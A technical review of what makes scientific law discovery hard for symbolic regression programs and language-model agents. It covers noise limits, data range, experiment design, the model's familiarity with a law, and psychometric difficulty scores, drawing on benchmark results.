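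s = √( V / (exp((2D + (k − 1) ln N)/N) − 1) )

Setting V to 1 makes s the noise level, which is the typical error relative to the variation in the output. For a law with three constants, the equation gives:

| Data points (N) | Extra length of the law (D) | Highest tolerable noise level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 nats | 1.72 |
| 100 | 20 nats | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 10 nats | 5.4 |

A law can thus remain learnable even when the errors are larger than the signal. Each data point adds only a little evidence, ½ ln(1 + V/s²) nats, but the evidence accumulates. The same equation also shows how many data points a law needs at a given noise level:

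| Noise level | Points needed if D = 10 | Points needed if D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 30 |
| 1 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 134 | 228 |
| 5 | 855 | 1,389 |

In the simple code that treats all symbols alike, an extra binary operator adds about 4.2 nats. A law with D = 10 therefore needs 13 more data points at a noise level of 1, but less than one more at a noise level of 0.01. With data as clean as most benchmarks provide, a longer formula is harder to discover almost entirely because of the search, not because it requires more evidence.

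This limit could simplify a difficulty score. When Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues divided the noise by the limit, the success rates for both formulas and every amount of data fell on a single curve, so one ratio replaced three separate properties. But the result comes from only two formulas and a solver that is close to ideal.

### What the limit assumes

D depends on the solver's prior, which in this study reflects a collection of published formulas. A solver with good reason to expect a particular law has a smaller D. If D were 0, the limit for 100 points would rise from 1.72 to 3.2. The paper's claim that a law is unlearnable "by any method" covers only methods with the same prior and no other information.

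The derivation also assumes independent, normally distributed errors of constant size, only in the output. Its approximation of the penalty for fitted constants requires a reasonable number of data points. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues expect other kinds of noise to produce the same general behaviour, but the numbers would change.

The most serious simplification is to compare the true law only with a constant, ignoring every rival formula in between. The calculation works for any rival if V becomes the mean squared gap between the true law and the rival's best fit, and the other terms become differences in length and in the number of constants. The better a simple wrong formula fits, the lower the noise limit. Suppose a formula that is 10 nats shorter and has two fewer constants accounts for 99% of the variation. V is then 0.01, and the noise limit for 100 points falls from 1.72 to 0.17.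 If the formula accounts for 99.9999%, the limit falls to 0.0017. If it fits perfectly, V is zero and no amount of data can identify the true law.

In the experiment, the true law began to lose to other formulas at a noise level of 0.6. The program sampled almost no trivial formulas at noise levels below 2, so the first formulas to beat the true law must have been of intermediate length.

### What solvers manage

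To test AI Feynman, Udrescu and Tegmark started with noise of one millionth of the typical output and multiplied it by ten until the program failed. Their tables give the following results for the 100 equations from the Feynman lectures:

| Relative noise | Equations recovered |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 95 |
| 10⁻³ | 74 |
| 10⁻² | 39 |

The paper describes the last figure as almost half, and its tables list no equation that the program recovered at a noise level of 10⁻¹. Between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², each tenfold increase in noise lowers the program's log-odds of success by about 1.7 on average. This estimate is rough because the program had been tuned on these equations.

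The variables used to write a law can affect how hard it is to discover more than the law itself does. Coulomb's law, which has the same form as gravitation, needed only 10 data points and tolerated noise of 10⁻² when the table listed the distance between the charges. Gravitation needed a million points and tolerated noise of only 10⁻⁵ when the table listed the coordinates of both bodies instead. In theory, the coordinate formula should tolerate far more noise. It has 23 nodes and 15 different symbols, so D is about 62 nats in the simple code, and it has no constants to fit because G is a column in the table. With 100,000 points, it should be distinguishable from a constant even if the noise is 30 times the signal. That limit would be lower if the law had to be distinguished from closer rivals, but probably not three million times lower, which is what it would take to reach 10⁻⁵.

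AI Feynman fails to find the law when the data are too noisy because it solves the problem in a chain of steps, each with its own tolerance. Even on perfect data, its neural network has an error between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ of the typical output, and this error acts as noise in the later steps. Udrescu and Tegmark also chose tolerances that made the program return nothing rather than an approximate formula. They did not adjust the tolerances for each equation, and expect that doing so would let the program handle more noise in some cases.

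Language-model agents can be just as sensitive to noise. On NewtonBench, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini data with four levels of Gaussian noise, from 0.0001 to 0.1. They report that the lowest level alone reduced accuracy by 12–16%. The score fell from 53.1% to about 39% (a loss of 0.6 logits) if they mean percentage points, or to about 46% (a loss of 0.3 logits) if they mean a share of the original score. Accuracy fell further as the noise rose to 0.1, while the prediction error stayed fairly stable.

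Lack of information can't easily explain this. For a law as long as Newton's original, 20 measurements are enough to favor the law over a constant up to a noise level of about 0.4, and agents could take up to 200. Poor arithmetic is also an unlikely cause, because the agent lost about as much accuracy when it had a code interpreter. Such slight noise doesn't hide a simple power law either. If the force falls as r^1.5 and each reading is off by one part in 10,000, measuring the force at one distance and again at twice that distance gives the exponent to within about 0.0002.

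A more plausible explanation is that noise removes an exact check. In perfect data, the right formula reproduces every reading to the last digit, so a few matches come close to proving it. With any noise, even the right formula leaves small errors, and the agent has to judge whether they are noise or a sign that the formula is wrong. The stable prediction error fits this explanation because it suggests that agents settle for wrong formulas that predict well. The equations surrounding the law may also magnify noise if the agent has to subtract nearly equal quantities, as in estimating derivatives from differences. Telling agents how large the noise is would help to separate the two explanations, because it would restore a standard for judging a fit without making the readings more precise.

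Kabra and colleagues found a pattern closer to the theory in LLM-AutoSciLab, their system that combines language models with PySR. As they added noise to NewtonBench and the enzyme tasks, recovery dropped abruptly, while prediction error rose gradually. They suggest that weak noise only makes the estimated constants less precise, while stronger noise makes rival formulas impossible to tell apart with the measurements allowed.

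### The range of the data

The range of values that the data cover can matter more than the number of points. For a force that follows 1/r², the standard deviation of the force is about 330 times larger when r runs evenly from 1 to 10 than when it runs evenly from 10 to 11. If the instrument's error is the same size at every distance, the noise can therefore be about 330 times larger before a constant describes the data equally well.

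Widening the range helps more when the rival law is closer to the true one. The best straight line typically misses the true curve by 0.00002 between 10 and 11, and by 0.12 between 1 and 10, which is about 6,500 times as much. The evidence from each point depends on the square of this gap, so if the noise is much larger than the gap in both ranges, it would take about 40 million points in the narrow range to match one point in the wide range.

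A benchmark that gives every solver the same table fixes this part of the difficulty in advance. In an interactive benchmark, the tester sets the allowed range, but the agent may still explore only a small part of it.

### Where rival laws disagree

An agent that chooses its own experiments can also look for conditions under which the remaining candidate laws predict different results. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, gives an approximate upper bound, in nats, on what one measurement can reveal about which law is right:

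½ ln(1 + variance of the predictions / s²)

The variance here is the spread of the candidate laws' predictions for that experiment, weighted by each law's probability. The expression has the same form as the evidence per data point in the limit on noise, with the disagreement between candidates in place of V.

For example, the two formulas for altered gravitation, (m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 and (m₁ + 1)²(m₂ + 1)²/(4r^1.5), fit the same one-at-a-time scans. They agree whenever either mass is 1, so no number of measurements there can distinguish them. With both masses at 3 and r at 1, the formulas predict 36 and 64. If they are equally probable, the variance of the predictions is 14², or 196, and an agent needs ln 2 = 0.69 nats to decide between them. With an error of 1, a single measurement is enough. With an error of 100, each measurement gives at most 0.01 nats, so the agent needs at least 70 measurements.

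An agent can calculate the disagreement only between laws it has thought of. In Kabra and colleagues' tests, a standard Bayesian method for choosing experiments recovered 32% of the enzyme laws but only 11% of the NewtonBench laws. PySR recovered 24% of the NewtonBench laws without choosing its experiments. The Bayesian method recovered no laws on the harder enzyme tasks, and Kabra and colleagues suggest this was because the true laws were not among its candidates.

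### How many measurements good designs save

Three studies from 2026 report large reductions in the data needed, but none clearly shows how much of the reduction comes from choosing better experiments. Mandve and Fernando cut the number of measurements on NewtonBench laws of medium difficulty by well over half with Explore-Then-Commit, a procedure that begins with one-at-a-time scans. They compared picking points at random with two rules that pick points where the proposed laws disagree. The table shows the results for models with a code interpreter, with 24 attempts in each case.

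| Choice of measurements | GPT-4.1-mini: laws recovered | Measurements per attempt | GPT-4.1: laws recovered | Measurements per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses freely | 4 | 22.5 | 9 | 43.0 |
| Largest variance between laws | 10 | 8.3 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Largest gap between pairs of laws | 10 | 8.3 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Random | 9 | 9.0 | 11 | 9.2 |

Random choice did about as well as either rule, though the resulting formulas had somewhat larger prediction errors. The savings must therefore come mostly from the rest of the procedure, such as its cap on measurements per round. The models that chose freely had no enforced cap, so they may have taken measurements they didn't need. All the data were also noiseless. If a few exact readings determine a law, almost any sensible set will do, so a good design can improve little.

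LLM-AutoSciLab uses disagreement more directly. A small language model proposes many laws, a larger one condenses these into a few rival laws, and the system measures where their predictions differ most. Once refitting on resampled data keeps producing the same law, the system switches to measurements that refine the constants. When Kabra and colleagues removed the link between the hypotheses and the choice of experiments, performance dropped substantially on all three of their benchmarks.

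Their estimate of the saving in measurements is less reliable. According to the abstract, the system is two to five times more sample-efficient than the strongest alternatives. For NewtonBench, the main text reports that the strongest alternatives that choose experiments need 2.6 to 3.1 times as many measurements to match it, but also that the second-best method fails to match it even with five times as many. Language models working alone need at least 5.2 times as many measurements on every benchmark according to the main text, but only 2.75 to 2.92 times as many on NewtonBench according to the appendix. The saving is probably at least twofold, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

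Murphy's Model Discovery Agent tackles the same enzyme tasks with 25 measurements, each with about 1% noise. Repeating an experiment returns the same reading, so the agent can't average the noise away and has to vary the conditions. It keeps up to 24 candidate laws and weights them by an approximate description length, as Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues do. It then takes measurements where the weighted predictions disagree most relative to the noise. When no candidate fits well, a language model proposes new ones.

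Murphy reports that this agent is substantially more sample-efficient than LLM-AutoSciLab at predicting reaction rates under new conditions. Some of the advantage may come from prior knowledge, because the agent starts with nine standard rate laws, and the answer to nine of the 57 tasks is a standard mechanism. The comparison also covers only the 115 of 171 attempted runs in which LLM-AutoSciLab produced a law that Murphy could evaluate at every budget.

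Well-designed experiments don't guarantee that a system finds the right form of a law. In one task, the reaction rate rises as a power of the concentration. After 15 measurements, the Model Discovery Agent had chosen a formula that levels off at high concentrations, and it failed the accuracy test. LLM-AutoSciLab's formula was close to a power law and passed. On a law that combined inhibition with an effect of temperature, LLM-AutoSciLab fitted a product of powers and failed badly, while the Model Discovery Agent found the right law but included some unnecessary factors.

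### Noise in a difficulty score

Testers could combine noise, amount of data and range into one number in a difficulty score, the logarithm of the actual noise divided by the highest tolerable noise. They should calculate the highest tolerable noise against both a constant and the best-fitting simple formula, and use the lower result. For interactive tasks, they can base this calculation on a well-designed set of measurements within the agent's budget, although the number will understate the difficulty for an agent that chooses its measurements badly.

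The effect of this number on success has to be measured in trials with each family of solvers, since AI Feynman loses accuracy at noise levels that would hardly affect an ideal solver. Noiseless tasks need their own category because the logarithm of zero is not finite, and because solvers can check a formula by exact agreement, which they can't do with real measurements.

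## Familiarity with the law

A language model may recall a law from its training data or guess it from the names of the variables, whereas PySR searches in the same way whether the columns of its table are headed "mass" and "distance" or "x₁" and "x₂". A difficulty scale for language models therefore needs to include how familiar the law is to the model, which was unnecessary for older programs.

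A solver that is familiar with a law gives it a higher prior probability, which shortens the law's description for that solver. A model that reads "force", "mass" and "distance" might give Newton's formula a probability of 90%, which cuts its description to 0.1 nats, from 18.7 in the simple code.

By the same reasoning, a familiar but wrong law should do little harm. Suppose the true exponent is 1.5 and the model gives Newton's law a 90% probability. All other formulas share the remaining 10%, so the true law needs ln 10, or 2.3 nats, more evidence than if the model had ruled out Newton's law from the start. Precise measurements at two distances refute Newton's law and provide that extra evidence. But agents don't always give up a refuted law. Gemini-2.5-flash, for example, submitted the textbook law of heat transfer even though its own data contradicted it.

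### Withholding what the agent knows

*PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos et al., 2025) varies how much information the agent gets while keeping each law the same. It turns 97 problems from PHYBench, a collection of physics problems with worked solutions, into simulators. The agent sets the inputs, sees the output, and has up to 100 experiments to find the equation. The table shows the share of problems each model solved at four levels of information.

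| Level | What the agent sees | Gemini-2.5-flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The problem text, descriptions of the variables and their usual names | 66.0% | 62.9% | 22.7% |
| 2 | Descriptions and usual names | 49.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| 3 | Usual names only | 36.1% | 32.0% | 21.6% |
| 4 | Meaningless names, such as var₁ | 30.9% | 27.8% | 12.4% |

From level 1 to level 4, o4-mini lost 1.5 logits. Removing the problem text accounts for 0.9, removing the descriptions for 0.4, and replacing the names for 0.2. The problem text contains enough information to derive the law without experiments. Removing it may therefore have hurt mainly because the model could no longer reason from known principles, and recall of the formula may have mattered little.

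Agents partly made up for missing information with more experiments. In its successful attempts, o4-mini averaged 7 experiments at level 1 and 20 at level 4.

Information mattered most in problems with many variables. With four to six variables, replacing the names made little difference, but with seven to nine it lowered success substantially. The two reasoning models, Gemini-2.5-flash and o4-mini, solved problems with ten or more variables only at level 1. A difficulty score that subtracts a fixed amount for familiarity would miss this interaction.

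Models also solved some problems when given less information but failed the same problems when given more. Chen and colleagues interpret this as inconsistent use of prior knowledge. Chance may explain part of it, since the success rates are consistent with models attempting each problem only once at each level.

### Rearranged laws and invented terms

Other benchmarks keep the names and change the formula. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, created 111 problems by taking equations from the Feynman lectures and swapping the output with one of the inputs. Treated this way, the law of gravitation could become a formula for distance:

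r = √(G m₁ m₂ / F)

They kept the rearranged formulas within the size range of the originals and dropped any that a language model could produce without data. Another 128 problems combine standard terms with invented ones. For example, −kA² is a standard term for the rate at which a substance of concentration A reacts, and kA²/(1 + βA⁴) is an invented one. GPT-4o proposed the terms and checked that they were new in context, and two experts reviewed the results.

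The best system recovered 31.5% of the rearranged laws. Shojaee and colleagues also quote a best score of 28.1% for the problems with invented terms, but this comes from materials science alone. Their results for all four disciplines imply that the best system recovered the law in about 14% of these problems.

Systems did much worse on the rearranged laws than on the original Feynman equations of the same formula size, even for formulas of 15 nodes or fewer. This suggests that familiarity helped with the originals. But rearranging a law also changes its form. For example, the rearranged law of gravitation contains a square root. PySR has not learned laws from textbooks, so running it on both versions would show how much of the gap comes from form.

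The rearranged laws may also still be partly familiar, because they can keep recognisable algebraic patterns (*A-SR*, 2026). Results collected in *L2G-SR* (2026) fit this concern. Prompting alone, with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, gave formulas accurate to within 1% on 34% of the rearranged laws. LLM-SR, which uses the same model to guide an evolutionary search, did no better. On the problems with invented terms, prompting alone reached that accuracy on only about 6%, and LLM-SR on about 21%.

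Scores on the benchmark have since risen unevenly. The next table compares the best results from 2025 with those of *InsightSR* (2026), a system that uses the language model Qwen-3.5 27B. A problem counts as solved if the formula's error is at most 10% at every test point, which tests the formula's predictions without requiring it to match the true law.

| Problems | Best result in 2025 | InsightSR |
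|---|---|---|
| Rearranged laws | 50.5% | 80.2% |
| Invented terms, materials science | 88.3% | 92.0% |
| Invented terms, chemistry | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Invented terms, biology | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Invented terms, physics | 36.4% | 40.9% |

Nearly all the progress is on the rearranged laws. A better memory for physics would help most with these, although better algebra could also explain the progress. When the law contains invented terms, the solver has to study the data. The agent in *SR-Scientist* does this by writing its own analysis code. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), removing its analysis tool cut the share of problems it fitted to within 1% from 63.6% to 35.7% with one model, and reduced it by less with two others.

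Recovery of the true formula remains poor. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) reports that no method it tested recovered formulas satisfactorily, especially formulas with invented terms. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports recovery rates below 10%, with GPT-5 as the judge and instructions meant to stop it from altering the constants in the true equation. The 31.5% rate from 2025 came from a GPT-4o judge, so it isn't comparable to the rates below 10%.

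### Published laws with new structure

SciLaws-Bench, described in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, measures familiarity more directly. Each of 14 models saw only the inputs and output of a problem and tried five times to write the best published formula. A model counted as recalling the formula if at least three attempts had the right structure. All 14 models recalled the formula in 11 of the 118 problems, and no model recalled it in 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, 44%.

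The models then attempted each problem in two settings. In one, they received real data and tried to predict unseen measurements better than the published formulas do. In the other, they experimented on a simulator whose hidden law was a published formula with new structure. For example, a law for ground shaking in earthquakes gained a term that weakens the shaking with distance. The simulator's constants and noise came from the real data.

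| Average result over the models | Formula recalled by all models | Formula recalled by none |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered the published part of the altered law | 92% | 61% |
| Recovered the whole altered law | 12–13% | 12–13% |
| Beat the published formulas on real data | 12% | 36% |

A familiar formula made the published part about 2 logits easier to recover but gave no advantage on the whole law. Among attempts that recovered the published part, about 14% also found the new structure when the formula was familiar and about 20% when it was not. Agents may stop looking once they have found something they recognise. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models found the published form and none found the rest of the law. However, the familiar and unfamiliar groups contain different problems, and well-known formulas may be shorter. They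 may also be harder to beat on real data because they are good.

GPT-6, the strongest model, depended little on familiarity. It recovered 42% of all the altered laws and 39% of those based on formulas that no model had recalled.

### Laws published after training

A model can't have memorised a law published after its training data ended. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) compares 20 historical laws with 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026. Each law also has an altered version. The next table shows how often GPT-6 Astra's formula predicted every test value within a set tolerance.

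| Law | No data | Four observations chosen for it | Its own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, original | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Historical, altered | 0% | 20% | 95% |
| Recent, original | 24% | 90% | 100% |
| Recent, altered | 0% | 42% | 99% |

Given four observations, all nine models in the study did worse on the altered historical laws than on the altered recent ones. This would be expected if knowing a famous law makes an altered version harder to discover, but Zhao and colleagues altered the two groups by different methods.

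Memory can't fully explain why altering a law makes it harder to discover. Altering the recent laws lowered GPT-6 Astra's success with four observations from 90% to 42%, or 2.6 logits, even though it had probably never seen the originals. The alterations may have made the formulas more complex, or less like what a physicist would guess from the description. Even with no data, the model accurately predicted 24% of the original recent laws, so general knowledge helps substantially.

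Most of the disadvantage disappeared when GPT-6 Astra had no limit on the number of experiments it could run. It typically needed three to six experiments for an original recent law and between 9 and 64 for an altered one. But its formulas were often only good approximations. They matched the true expression exactly in 1.7% of attempts for the altered historical laws, compared with 63% for the originals.

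### Worlds with different physics

*DiscoverPhysics* goes further and uses 22 invented worlds, with features such as forces that fade unusually fast with distance, forces that change over time, invisible particles and extra dimensions. The agent places particles, watches them move with about 5% noise in their positions, and submits a program and a written explanation. It passes only if the program predicts new motion well and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 on a rubric written by experts.

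Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds with one attempt at each and 50% with five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%, and the best open model, Qwen3.5-397B, passed 5% and 9%. The strongest models failed most consistently on worlds with hidden structure. GPT-5.5 often never considered the right kind of law. Its explanations barely improved after the fourth round of experiments, while Claude Opus 4.7's kept improving up to the sixteenth.

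It isn't clear how much of this difficulty comes from unfamiliarity, because many of the worlds also have hidden variables. The physics is also partly familiar, since one world uses a screened force like the one Hideki Yukawa proposed in 1935 to explain what holds atomic nuclei together.

The instructions in DiscoverPhysics warn agents that the laws of physics may differ from ours. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave no such warning. It placed 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes, where one physical law had been changed, and invited them to explore. GPT-6 Astra discovered and properly tested the altered law in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. When a ball at rest suddenly started moving in one room, GPT-6 Astra dropped its plan and investigated. Gemini-3.7-Flash saw a similar event but carried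 on with its planned tests.

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each room, its successes rose from 7 to 12 out of 42 runs (16.7% to 28.6%). Chance could explain the gap, but testers should still report any such warning, since the agent then knows not to trust the familiar law.

### What each method changes

Every way of making a law unfamiliar leaves something recognisable, and most also change another property that affects difficulty. The table uses gravitation as an example.

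| Method | Example | What may stay familiar | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming the variables | m₁, m₂ and r become var₁, var₂ and var₃ | The formula, once the data suggest it | The solver loses units and physical meaning |
| Rearranging the law | Find r from F, m₁ and m₂ | The physics and parts of the formula | Form, and the range of the output |
| Mutating the law | The exponent becomes 1.5 | The rest of the formula | Often size, and whether the variables separate |
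| Adding an invented term | A second force acts at short range | The original term | Size and form |
| Choosing an obscure or recent law | A relation from a new paper | General principles of the field | Potentially every other property |
| Inventing a world | Invisible particles also attract the bodies | Concepts such as force and charge | Often hidden variables and derivatives |

Renaming is the cleanest method, because the law and the data stay the same. The difficulty doesn't change for a program like PySR, though AI Feynman could no longer use units to help it. Obscure laws are the hardest to compare with familiar ones. *Phy-SRBench* (Makke and Chawla) uses equations from high-energy physics that models have not necessarily memorised, but these may also differ from textbook laws in many other ways.

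Altering a known law does not always make it unfamiliar. In Numberwang, a small experiment with hidden rules about lists of integers, one rule was that an even number n must be followed by n/2 and an odd one by 5n + 1. This rule proved easier than eggsyntax and ncase had expected. They suggest that the models had read many descriptions of the hailstone sequence, which uses 3n + 1 instead. A model that recognised the halving step would only have had to change the 3 to a 5. To avoid such hints, the artificial worlds planned for their main experiment also use invented words, such as "zorple" for a type of object and "zibblosity" for one of its properties.

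### Removing familiarity or measuring it

If a benchmark rewards recall, its scores will exaggerate how well models would do on open problems, where there is no known law to recall. Invented words and laws reduce this risk. But scientists who study a new material use what they know about atoms, forces and energy to decide what to measure. Hiding the names of the variables keeps the agent from using such knowledge, which makes the test harder than real research in that respect.

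A better approach is to keep the names and context and measure familiarity separately. Testers can then exclude laws a model already knows, or adjust scores for that familiarity, without penalising the model for understanding physics.

The simplest way to measure a model's familiarity with a law is to give it the task description without any data, ask for the formula many times, and record the share of correct answers, p. The law's description length for that model is about −ln p. If 60 out of 100 answers are correct, this is 0.5 nats. If none out of 1,000 is correct, p is probably below 0.3% and the description length above 5.8 nats. Much longer description lengths are hard to measure by sampling, but if a model's weights are published, testers could calculate the probability of the formula's text directly.

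Testers should check the formula as well as its predictions. Without data, GPT-6 Astra made accurate predictions for 24% of the recent laws but never wrote the exact expression.

This measure misses laws that a model recognises only after seeing some data. A model asked for an unknown rule about integers would be unlikely to propose the hailstone sequence, but it might recognise the sequence from a few examples. To detect this, testers could compare a mutated law with an invented one of the same size and form. If the two are equally hard for PySR but not for the language model, the difference in logits measures hidden familiarity.

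A law's familiarity depends on the model, so no single value will suit every solver. Testers could average over a panel of models, as the tiers in SciLaws-Bench roughly do, but they would need to repeat the measurement for each new generation of models. Once a benchmark's altered laws are public, later models may train on them, and a law with an exponent of 1.5 could become as easy to recall as Newton's.

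## Combining the properties into one difficulty score

The simplest way to turn a law's properties into one score is to give each property a weight in logits and add up the results. Suppose each extra operator adds 0.5 logits of difficulty for PySR and each irrelevant variable adds 0.8, roughly in line with the earlier estimates. Adding four operators and two irrelevant variables would make a law 3.6 logits harder, cutting a success rate of 90% to about 20%. This works only if the weights are similar across laws and solvers.

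### The linear logistic test model

Educational testers have a standard model for such sums. Gerhard Fischer published the linear logistic test model in 1973, starting from the idea that a question's difficulty comes from the mental operations it takes to answer it. The Rasch model gives each task a difficulty of its own. Fischer's model replaces these separate difficulties with a sum:

difficulty = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

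Each q is the amount of one property in the task, such as the number of operators, and testers set it in advance. Each w is the weight of that property, which is the same for every task and solver. To estimate the weights, testers record which solvers succeeded on which tasks, then use a program to find the weights that make those results most probable. With these weights, they can score a new task before anyone has attempted it.

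*Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R* (Baghaei and Kubinger, 2015) describes Fischer's first application of the model, to a calculus test with 29 problems. Fischer listed eight rules the problems required, such as the product rule and the derivative of a sine. Six of the eight had a significant effect, and the rules' difficulties, summed for each problem, correlated at 0.87 with the difficulties the Rasch model gave for each problem separately.

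Fischer first counted how many times each problem used a rule, and some weights came out negative, as if needing a rule made a problem easier. He suggested that students who have mastered a rule can apply it twice as easily as once. When he recorded only whether a problem needed the rule, all the weights became positive. Kubinger later found that counts could also work. For a law that contains four multiplications, testers can likewise count all four or record only that the law uses multiplication, and they can fit the model both ways to see which predicts better.

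The correlation of 0.87 means that the sum accounts for 76% of the variation in difficulty, but this overstates its predictive power. In an ordinary regression, eight arbitrary properties would account for about 8/28, or 29%, of the variation among 29 problems by chance. In Baghaei and Kubinger's example, four properties accounted for 34% of the variation among 12 reading questions, slightly less than the roughly 36% expected by chance. A fair test of predictive power requires tasks that were not used in the fitting.

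### Why the properties must vary independently

Suppose every extra operator in a benchmark's laws brings one extra variable with it. Weights of 0.5 for an operator and 0.8 for a variable then give the same predictions as weights of 1.3 and 0, so no amount of testing on that benchmark can show which pair is right. If the two properties instead have a correlation of 0.9, testers can estimate both weights, but they need about five times as many tasks as they would with independent properties to get the same precision.

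Some tasks must also combine properties. If one group of tasks has only noise, another only hidden variables and a third only irrelevant variables, nothing connects the groups, and Baghaei and Kubinger warn that the estimation fails. The estimation also can't give a weight to a property that is the same in every task, such as a noise level of 1%.

A factorial design meets these requirements by including every combination of the chosen levels. NewtonBench is partly factorial because it combines every level of law with every kind of system, so its results can separate the effect of the law from that of the surrounding equations.

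### A worked example from NewtonBench

GPT-5 recovered 90.3% of the easy laws in isolation. Its odds of success were 0.903/0.097, or 9.3, and the natural logarithm of 9.3 is 2.23. It recovered 87.5% of the hard laws, which gives ln(0.875/0.125), or 1.95. Moving from easy to hard laws therefore lowered GPT-5's log-odds of success by 0.28 logits. The table repeats this for the other settings and for o4-mini, with log-odds in brackets, using Zheng and colleagues' published results for models without a code interpreter.

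| Model | Setting | Easy laws | Hard laws | Step in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Isolated | 90.3% (2.23) | 87.5% (1.95) | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | Simple system | 92.4% (2.50) | 64.6% (0.60) | 1.90 |
| GPT-5 | Complex system | 72.9% (0.99) | 40.3% (−0.39) | 1.38 |
| o4-mini | Isolated | 88.9% (2.08) | 52.8% (0.11) | 1.97 |
| o4-mini | Simple system | 68.1% (0.76) | 22.2% (−1.25) | 2.01 |
| o4-mini | Complex system | 47.2% (−0.11) | 2.8% (−3.55) | 3.44 |

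If a plain sum were correct, all six steps would be equal, but they range from 0.28 to 3.44.

The resulting errors are large. Moving an easy law from isolation into a complex system lowers GPT-5's odds of recovering it by 1.24 logits. Subtracting another 0.28 logits for a hard law gives a predicted recovery rate of 67% for hard laws in complex systems, but GPT-5 recovered 40.3%. Applying GPT-5's weights to o4-mini gives a predicted rate of 64%, but o4-mini recovered 2.8%.

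The properties therefore interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of another. If the law and the system affected success independently, the success rates would multiply, and GPT-5 would have recovered 0.729 × 0.875 / 0.903, or 71%, of the hard laws in complex systems. The actual interaction is even stronger than this calculation implies.

Other models show less interaction. The next table gives the same step, from easy to hard laws, in logits.

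| Model | Isolated | Simple system | Complex system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

A plain sum describes the Gemini models fairly well. It predicts that Gemini-2.5-pro will recover 12% of the hard laws in complex systems, and the model recovered 16.7%. A sum also fits PySR's results on the Feynman equations with realistic ranges, where irrelevant variables lower its performance by 1.8 logits on the easy set and 2.1 on the medium set.

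### Small samples and ceilings

Some of the differences between steps may be due to chance. Each percentage comes from four attempts at each of 36 laws. If all 144 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5's step would run from about −0.5 to 1.0 in isolation and from 1.2 to 2.6 in simple systems. But attempts at the same law tend to end the same way. If they always did, there would be only 36 independent results, and the two intervals would be twice as wide and would overlap. o4-mini's step of 3.44 depends on only four successes, and two more would have reduced it to 3.02.

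GPT-5's high scores in isolation may also make the step look smaller than it is. Suppose its log-odds of success are +6 on nine tenths of the laws and −6 on the rest, so that it nearly always finds the first group and almost never finds the second. Its average success rate is then 89.8%. If every law becomes 2 logits harder, the average falls only to 88.4%, and the step calculated from the two averages is just 0.15 logits. The laws do vary widely in difficulty. On average, the models recovered 76% of the isolated laws based on Fourier's law of heat conduction, but only 27% of those based on the Bose–Einstein distribution.

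Grading errors also matter most near 0% and 100%. The language model that judged the formulas agreed with human experts in 98.3% of cases, so a model that got every formula right might still score slightly below 100%.

To reduce these problems, testers should fit the model to the results for individual laws instead of averages, and include enough laws that are neither trivial nor impossible for each solver. Many existing test sets have too few such laws. In Bruneton's tests, both PySR and QDSR recovered 48 of the 117 equations in every run, so those equations don't help compare the two programs.

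### Predicting difficulty before testing

Researchers have tried to predict the difficulty of other kinds of tasks, with moderate success. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of coding tasks with the Rasch model, then used regression to predict it from features of each task. In one version, a language model supplied the features by rating each task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires.

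They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table compares the predictions with a baseline that ignores differences between tasks and with an upper limit that uses the results being predicted.

| What was new | Baseline | Predicted from ratings | Upper limit |
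|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| Tasks in GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

In each row, the ratings closed 30–40% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit. They did best on new tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where they closed just over half.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, object that AUC can be high even if the predictor has no information about the tasks, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. In their data, giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715. This makes an AUC of 0.74 less impressive than it sounds, but it doesn't undermine the gains Ge and colleagues found, since their baseline also accounted for each agent's strength.

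Krsteski and Meyer instead checked whether their predictions put the tasks within a benchmark in the right order. They used 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including coding, mathematics and web navigation. They predicted difficulty from features such as the length of the task description and how uncertain small language models were about each next word in a piece of reasoning about the task. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.399 for new tasks and 0.225 for new benchmarks. If difficulties roughly follow a normal distribution, the task predicted to be the harder of two would actually be harder about 64% of the time for new tasks and 58% for new benchmarks.

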